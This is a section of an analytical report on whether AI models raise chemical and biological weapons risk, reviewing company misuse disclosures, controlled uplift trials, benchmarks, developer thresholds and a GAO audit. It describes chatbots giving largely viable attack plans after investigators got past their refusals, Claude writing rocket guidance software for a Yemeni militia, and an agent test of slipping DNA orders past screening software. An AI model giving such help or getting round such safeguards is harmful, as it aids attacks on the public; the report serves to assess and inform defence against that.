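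These failures of the company's safeguards are worrying, but it is hard to tell from them who wants a weapon. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian account of the investigation, users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and people who knew of the exchanges could not say whether the requests were real efforts or attempts to test the models. Some questioners are certainly testers. In November 2026, for example, federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*).

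Other questions about poison concern ordinary crime. One of the users OpenAI banned had mentioned killing his parents. Mint's *‘An echo chamber’* describes a lawsuit in which a North Carolina man claims that his wife used ChatGPT to plan his poisoning. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence.

OpenAI's published reports deal largely with other kinds of abuse. Nimmo (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, whose activities included political repression, scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns. In his view, they used AI to do familiar things faster and gained no new offensive abilities from it.

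#### Researchers with links to states

The most detailed evidence on biology comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The company believed it was the first private firm to publish evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons. It described five cases, all involving working scientists and most with some connection to a state. None involved a terrorist group or a lone attacker.

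| Research | What Claude did | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later edited research papers | The research continued |
| Adapting a bird virus to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical and the uplift limited |
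| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Saved time on a project that aimed to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them | Helped build both | Unclear, because the methods suit medicines and harmful compounds alike |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Unclear; the user wanted the reports kept vague |

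The scientists had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude, and some had disguised their work. That is suspicious, but a scientist who only wanted the best available tool and had no legal access to it in their country would also have a reason to hide. Anthropic said it was not claiming that any of them intended harm, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

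Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, went further. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Klein's statement fits the published evidence better, but outsiders cannot check either reading because the company withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the biological agents.

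In another case from the same report, the purpose was clear. A group in northern Yemen, which Volz identifies from the context as the Iran-backed Houthi militia, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its plans included a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its engineers asked Claude what had gone wrong.

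Anthropic treats this as conventional weapons work and found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. Claude did the work of software engineers for people who already had the hardware and the expertise to use it. This supports the view that capable organisations will use AI for weapons if they can, and that it can reduce their need for skilled labour. It also supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that some actors are neglected, although evidence from a rocket programme can't replace evidence about biological or chemical weapons.

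### Why a few cases prove little

No terrorist is publicly known to have used AI to make a working CBRN weapon. This is weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk, because successful attacks were so rare before AI that a few years without one would be likely either way. If AI had tripled the rate of successful attacks, from one a century to three, the chance of seeing none in four years would fall only from about 96% to about 89%. An attack next year would be stronger evidence of a higher rate than several more years without one would be of a lower rate, though investigators would still have to find out whether AI had helped.

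Attempts are more common than successes and would be more informative, but plotters hide them. People who tell a chatbot what they want to do are the most likely to be noticed. Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated, because a capable user can present the same work as ordinary research. Companies may therefore catch many harmless or incompetent people but miss the few who are dangerous.

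Each company also sees only part of what its users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and may involve several AI models. A plotter could split innocent-looking questions between two companies' chatbots and use an open-weight model for the rest. The group in Yemen had already built simulation software that worked without Claude, so banning its accounts did not take the software away.

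The number of cases can also overstate the threat. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*. With that many requests, the few hundred people who ask about biological weapons could all be students, novelists, testers and the morbidly curious. An increase in reports may also mean only that companies have started looking for such cases.

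The lack of lone attackers among Anthropic's five cases is not evidence that they are rarer than state scientists, because the company's search could not have found one. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the two toxin cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its regional restrictions, a rule that would not catch someone planning a poisoning in the United States.

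Police records avoid some of these problems, because investigators can compare what a suspect asked with what he built. But these records cover only people who were caught or who died in the attempt, and a company's records may reach the police only if the company decides to send them.

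## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Experiments can provide the comparison that police and company records lack. Researchers give one group an AI model, leave a similar group with only the internet, give both groups the same task and compare the results. If they assign people at random and enough people take part, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

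Four such studies, published between early 2024 and February 2026, concern biology. In one, teams planned attacks on paper. In two, beginners worked in a laboratory, and in the fourth, people worked on problems that could be solved on a computer. The results range from no measurable help to a large gain.

### RAND's planning exercise

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised researchers into 15 teams of three, who played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models. These 12 teams provided the main comparison. Three extra teams, all with a model, had unusual mixes of experience. The exercise lasted seven weeks, and each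 person could spend up to 80 hours on it. RAND did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Each plan received one score for its biology and one for its practical operation. The overall score was the square root of the two multiplied together, which makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan is hopeless. A plan that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other got 2.2, while a plan that scored 3 on both got 3.

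Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value for the difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range that the experts called satisfactory.

One model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but checking its answers took time. The exercise tested the models with their safeguards in place, so it did not show what an unrestricted model could have done.

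Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack, but their data support a weaker conclusion. With so few teams, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. The researchers estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams.

A team's make-up also seemed to matter more than its access to AI. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team that was expert in using language models, but its plan came mainly from careful reading of published research. Its score is also slightly inflated, because it skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last, although both could use a language model.

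Walsh (2024) argued that this study and another early experiment were too limited to be conclusive, and that researchers should use them to design better ones. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 100 participants, also found at most a slight gain that could have been due to chance, according to Chan and colleagues.

RAND also published a more worrying assessment by Brent and McKelvey. It does not strictly contradict the planning exercise, because Brent and McKelvey examined newer models and did not compare people with and without AI.

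### A pilot study at Los Alamos

A written plan does not show whether anyone could carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested practical work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience of laboratory biology, attempted a harmless three-day experiment. They had to insert DNA into bacteria, get the bacteria to make a protein, and prepare a sample for analysis. Five people had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

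On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group. The final difference of one person is far too small to show that AI helped.

Experts also advised participants who got stuck. This probably hid part of any benefit from AI, since participants without it could get the same kind of help from an expert.

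The researchers also watched how people used the AI. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid this error, but people complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers running such studies should focus more on how AI helps or hinders people and less on statistical significance, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. That is reasonable for a study of ten people, but a government deciding how strict its rules should be also needs to know roughly how much AI helps.

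They also recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because if most people succeed anyway, there is little room for improvement. But a task can also be too hard, as in a much larger trial where hardly anyone completed the main task even with AI.

### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects, so a "novice" here is someone new to laboratory work who may know a fair amount of biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet.

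The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- growing human cells
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a virus
- measuring RNA.

The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure of success.

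The experiment ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. Nobody could help them, but they could try as often as they liked.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The other group could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and videos, but the researchers blocked its access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the groups were drawn. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

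The funders, which included an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. The advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, who considers AI-assisted development of bioweapons a distant possibility.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better in four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

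These figures suggest that AI helped people grow cells, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.025 implies. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one result would look significant by luck. Leaving out people who missed sessions can also make the randomly assigned groups less alike.

#### What a null result means when nine people finish

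A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between groups, is good evidence that a treatment does little only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. In this trial only nine people completed the core sequence, five in the internet group and four in the AI group. Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead, but it would have needed about 13 in total for the difference to be statistically significant.

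The researchers had planned for many more people to succeed. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0% for the internet group and 27.0% for the AI group. If the researchers' assumption had been right, a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

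Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This means, roughly, that the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The trial is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase, but it cannot distinguish between no effect and an increase large enough to worry a government.

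About 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the sequence, even though they had eight weeks, a good laboratory and some of the best models available. But five people completed it using only the internet, so AI was not essential.

More than half of the internet group also grew cells. The researchers had expected this task to be harder, because it relies on tacit knowledge. The result weakens the tacit-knowledge argument for one routine procedure, but few people completed the whole sequence, which supports the argument.

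#### The estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as in the main comparison by coincidence.

For someone with a 20% chance of completing a task without AI, the central estimate would mean a 28% chance with it, and the interval would run from about 15% to about 52%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that it makes no difference or makes success less likely.

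This is the trial's best estimate of the size of the effect, but it is weaker evidence than a result from a test planned in advance. The researchers devised this post hoc analysis because so few people had finished. The estimate is also for a single typical task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. For the core sequence, however, the same model gave an estimate of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The AI group's weaker results in assembling DNA probably explain part of the difference.

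There was also some evidence that AI helped people get further even when they did not finish a task. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from about 81% to 96%, depending on the task. With more time, the AI group might have completed more tasks. It is also possible that AI mostly helped people start, and that they would still have failed at the later steps.

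### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much bigger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The researchers, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices eight groups of biology problems to solve on a computer. Some were multiple-choice, including questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. Others required programming or long written answers, and novices had up to 13 hours for the longest.

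Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice problems over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025.

Overall, AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the bottom of the interval is a substantial gain.

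On a difficult virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists had scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison does not show that a novice with AI could match an expert who also had it.

Only ten people did the written problems, and the researchers alternated their conditions by a fixed rule, not at random. Some participants already had experience testing AI models. A few found questions from two published tests online, although the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

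The scores partly measure the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. The average participant would have scored higher by copying that model's answers. A correct answer in this study therefore does not show that the novice understood it or could have used it.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, on which people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. All the participants had received the research paper that contained the method they needed, and the researchers suspect that AI didn't help because people only had to read the paper, not search for information. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other problems may have come from finding the right information quickly. However, this evidence is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions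 and the models sometimes refused to help.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because participants may have met obstacles they didn't mention. The figure is still a good reason to test safeguards with ordinary users.

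| Study | Participants | AI models | Result with AI | Result without AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues: attack plans on paper | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | Average score 3.30 out of 9 | Average score 3.52 out of 9 | p = 0.64; could detect a difference of about one point |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: a three-day laboratory experiment | 10 people | ChatGPT o1 | 4 of 5 finished | 3 of 5 finished | Too small for a meaningful test |
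| Hong and colleagues: the core sequence of laboratory tasks | 153 people | Leading models of mid-2025 | 4 of 77 finished (5.2%) | 5 of 76 finished (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62); pooled estimate per task 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues: computer-based biology problems | 57 people, in groups of 10 and 47 | Mostly models of early to mid-2025 | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

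### Why computer tasks and laboratory tasks may give different answers

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. Zhang's 4.16 and Hong's 1.42 are different kinds of numbers, because one compares odds and the other compares success rates. Still, the difference between a large, clear gain and a small, doubtful one is probably real, and it has several plausible explanations.

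When a task is done on a computer, a model can write the answer and the person only has to submit it, whereas in a laboratory the person has to carry out the answer as a series of physical actions, notice when something looks wrong, and repeat the work if it fails. Text may also be a poor way to teach these actions. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after seeing someone do it.

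The time available may matter too. A model helps a great deal when someone must answer a difficult question in a few hours. Over eight weeks, people without AI can read, watch videos and learn from their mistakes, so they may find out much of what the model could have told them at the start.

Many people also used the models poorly. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped them.

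Whether a task is done on a computer or in a laboratory does not fully explain how much AI helps. The AI group in Hong's trial gained most in growing cells, a hands-on task. It did worst in assembling DNA, which requires a lot of analysis that can be done on a computer. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they did not get the list right any sooner because the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Yet in Zhang's study, AI raised the average score on a programming task about DNA fragments from 16.7% to 77.8%. The people who did that task could program, which may have helped them use the models well.

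Both the models' mistakes and the novices' own lack of manual skill therefore seem to have limited what the novices could do. This matters for forecasts because a more accurate model could correct the mistakes without improving anyone's manual skill.

### What limits the studies

All the laboratory work used harmless substitutes for weapons work, because letting novices practise on something dangerous would be unethical. The results may therefore overstate or understate how much AI would help with weapons work. The experiment at Los Alamos and most of the tasks in Hong's trial involved standard techniques that many videos and written guides explain. AI might help more with a procedure that few people have explained clearly, or it might help less because the model would also have less material to draw on.

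Hong's participants did not have to get materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, any of which could stop a real attacker. They also completed the tasks separately, without combining the results into one working process. Hong and colleagues therefore caution that their trial does not show whether a novice could complete a whole project.

Four hours of training may be too little to learn how to get good answers from a model. Zhang's participants often did worse than the models they used, which suggests that better users could have gained more. An attacker with a year to prepare could learn a great deal about both AI and laboratory work.

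The volunteers had no wish to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial. A person driven by hatred or ideology might work harder and longer, but might also be less patient and less organised than a student who attends reliably for eight weeks. There is no obvious way to tell which difference matters more.

Small groups can also miss the rare novices who could use AI to do something exceptional. If one novice in a hundred could do this, a group of 77 would have only about a 54% chance of including at least one. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people in the AI group for studies of such rare successes, though a group of 100 would still have only a 63% chance.

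All four studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, so they did not measure how much more a new model helps than an older or open-weight one. They also covered only biology, so they provide no direct evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The models tested in these experiments are outdated by the time the results appear. RAND published its results about half a year after the date of the models it tested, and ChatGPT o1 was about a year old when the Los Alamos study came out. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and the paper followed six months after the trial ended. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current AI could do.

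As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues still relies on Hong's trial for evidence on novices in the laboratory. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model, but only on written plans.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that researchers cannot run a laboratory trial for every new model. They propose a few large trials to identify exactly where AI helps people, followed by cheaper tests of those points that developers could repeat with each release. This is a sensible use of limited money and laboratory time, but the cheaper tests would need occasional checking against laboratory trials with people, in case newer models help in ways the original trials did not reveal.

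## Model tests, developers' thresholds and official assessments

Officials judging a new release usually have to rely on tests of the model itself rather than trials with people. Developers and outside organisations run these tests. Developers then compare the results with limits they have set for themselves, and public bodies review this work or run their own tests.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

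A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to different models to compare their scores. Biology benchmarks range from general laboratory knowledge to practical problems of working with dangerous viruses. Specialists write the questions and usually leave out the most hazardous material.

Models now do very well on these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also beat expert scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on four biology tests that human experts have also taken.

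| Test | Questions | Expert score for comparison | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting (text questions only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

The expert scores look surprisingly low, partly because of how the tests are marked. In all but the advanced research test, each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. If each question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 77% of statements correctly would get about 21% of the questions right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get about 53% right. Beam's large lead over the virologists could therefore come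 from a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

The experts also worked under test conditions. In a real laboratory they could look things up, ask a colleague or run a small experiment. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, they answered only questions matched to their specialities, while the models answered every question.

A model that outscores the experts can give well-informed advice, at least on questions that someone else has framed. This removes one reason for reassurance, that the model knows too little to help. But a good score measures the model's knowledge, not the risk of an attack. The test supplies the problem and often the possible answers, which a novice working alone would not have. Most of the novices in Hong's study could not complete the laboratory work even with leading models.

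All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert score on the pathogen test, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. Beating the experts is therefore no longer a very useful warning sign, since nearly every capable model would do it.

#### Tests of agents and of chemistry

Tests in which a model works as an agent come closer to real work. Reflection used two, each with ten DNA sequences. In one, the agent had to plan how a laboratory could build a sequence from shorter pieces. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 scored attempts (82.1%), ranking eleventh of the 13 models. In the other, the agent tried to get a sequence past software that screens DNA orders. Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each sequence was counted. The higher figure matters more if the user can tell which attempt is best, which a novice probably could not. Nobody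 ordered or made any DNA, so neither test could show whether the plans would work with a real supplier or in a laboratory.

There is less evidence on chemistry. Reflection used a public test of 408 multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. Beam scored 62.4%, and scores for the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The company did not assess radiological or nuclear weapons as separate risks.

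### How developers turn results into decisions

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer describes the capability in advance, chooses tests for it, and decides whether a new model has reached it. The choice of tests matters because a threshold such as "expert-level help" can mean several things.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed "threshold exceedance criteria" to make these decisions more exact. The criteria divide the question of uplift into three parts: who counts as a non-expert, which attacks the test covers, and how much the model must improve the result.

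Participants had to plan attacks aimed at causing 100 or more casualties, twice the threshold in California's SB 53. The plans had to cover most of the path to an attack, from getting resources to delivery and evading the authorities. Some participants planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Others worked only with the model or only without it. Technical and operational specialists then marked the plans separately, without knowing which group had written them.

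The framework also separates the quality of a model's instructions from the model's effect on the user. It compares the instructions with those of a teacher who has a doctorate and is used to explaining technical subjects to non-experts. The tested model gave some expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains but material uplift only in the radiological one. It would therefore have crossed a developer's threshold in all four domains if the threshold were expert-level instruction, but in only one if it were material uplift.

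#### Capability shown and capability not ruled out

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI uses this rating for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do so, and described its decision as precautionary. Earlier that year, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert, which is meant to come before a model reaches the capability threshold.

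A developer needs evidence that its model gives the kind of help the threshold describes to show that the model has the capability, but it can say that it has not ruled the capability out if its tests leave the possibility open. Hong's laboratory trial, for example, did not show that AI helped novices complete the core sequence, but its results were compatible with AI more than doubling their success rate. With those results, a developer whose threshold was a doubling would have to say that it had not ruled the capability out.

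A developer may apply the same safeguards whether it has shown that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon or just can't rule it out, so the two findings are easy to confuse. A politician who cites OpenAI's rating as proof that ChatGPT can give such help has misread it. The rating still matters, because OpenAI could no longer offer the assurance that would have justified weaker safeguards.

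Precautionary ratings will probably become normal as models improve. A developer can rule out a capability fairly easily while a model fails simple tests. Once the model passes them all, the developer needs a trial with people to rule it out, and even a large trial may be inconclusive. A growing number of "High" ratings could therefore reflect the limits of the tests as well as more dangerous models.

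#### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for AI help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 the company wrote in the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

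These statements are compatible, because a model can save an organised group much time and expert labour without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But a developer can judge a model to be "below the threshold" and still consider it a serious help to the most capable attackers. A known weapon may also kill as many people as a new one. A government that reads only the threshold decision could miss the finding most relevant to its intelligence services.

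Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This rating is more worrying than "not CB-2" alone, but it still concerns what the model could contribute, not whether a user would get through the safeguards or succeed after doing so.

### The Beam report

In November 2026 Reflection AI reached a much more reassuring conclusion about Beam, rating the model's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited". The company uses that term when a model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. It called Beam's added contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial".

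Reflection and Anthropic are not really contradicting each other, because they tested different models and measured different things. Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Reflection's rating concerns what its model adds to those people can already download. By Reflection's standard, a dangerous model could still have a "Limited" effect if people could already download similar ones. This is another case of the dispute over baselines.

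The benchmark scores reasonably support Reflection's claim. Beam ranked in the middle in general biology and near the bottom in both DNA exercises. But it came first on the pathogen test and joint third in virology, so it is among the strongest free models on the subjects closest to biological weapons. Its lead on the pathogen test was tiny, however, and someone who already had one of the close competitors would gain little knowledge by switching.

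Reflection also ran a small trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. None had studied science or technology, and each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model. Nemesys Insights designed the scoring system with two outside specialists, and a specialist marked the plans.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

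That conclusion goes too far. Everyone in the trial used a model, so it could not measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet already offers. The score of 56 is also hard to dismiss as an outlier, because security agencies worry about the rare person who does unusually well with AI. If one Beam user in ten could do equally well, a group of ten would have about a 35% chance of including no such person. The trial is consistent with Beam adding little to Kimi K3, but it is weak evidence that either model is harmless.

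The cost of running a model may also affect the risk of misuse. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class, which makes a capable model more accessible to people who want to run one privately. Beam still has about 500 billion parameters and needs expensive equipment, so the effect on a lone novice is probably small. It might not be small for an organised group, and the benchmark scores would not measure that difference.

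Reflection trained Beam to refuse dangerous requests. On a test with 398 high-risk biology requests related to catastrophic harm, Beam refused 64.6%, and only one of the other 12 models refused more. It answered 97.2% of the harmless questions. However, Beam is an open-weight model, so users can alter it to refuse less.

### Official assessments

Some of the evidence available to governments does not come directly from AI developers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews existing research and does not test models. It concludes that general-purpose AI can give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including some practical knowledge that people usually learn in a laboratory. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the overall risk, given the remaining practical barriers.

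They give several reasons why the uncertainty is hard to reduce. A realistic experiment on weapons could break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Much of the relevant evidence about states is classified. These obstacles will remain even if governments pay for more research, so officials should not expect one study to settle the question.

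The UK AI Security Institute tests models directly. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from beginning to end. A plasmid is a small loop of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells, and designing one is routine for a trained biologist. Other research also finds that models do better on separate questions than on a whole project. In the same month, October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

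The following month, the institute made a broader criticism in a letter reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter was mainly about humans losing control of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse.

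In the United States, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, assesses unreleased models under the voluntary agreements described earlier. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Access to a model is useful evidence that its developer is cooperating, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe.

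### The GAO audit

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the audit, which the GAO published on November 18, 2026.

The audit concerned conventional attacks. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four initially blocked some requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans as far as they safely could through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged them "largely viable".

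The GAO wrote that many of the details were available on the internet, but that AI had completed in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The GAO added that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. The same two advantages, speed and unrequested advice, worry people about biological weapons.

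However, the auditors did not measure the time saved, so "weeks or months" is an informed estimate. Anthropic questioned whether the tests had shown any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The objection is fair because the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

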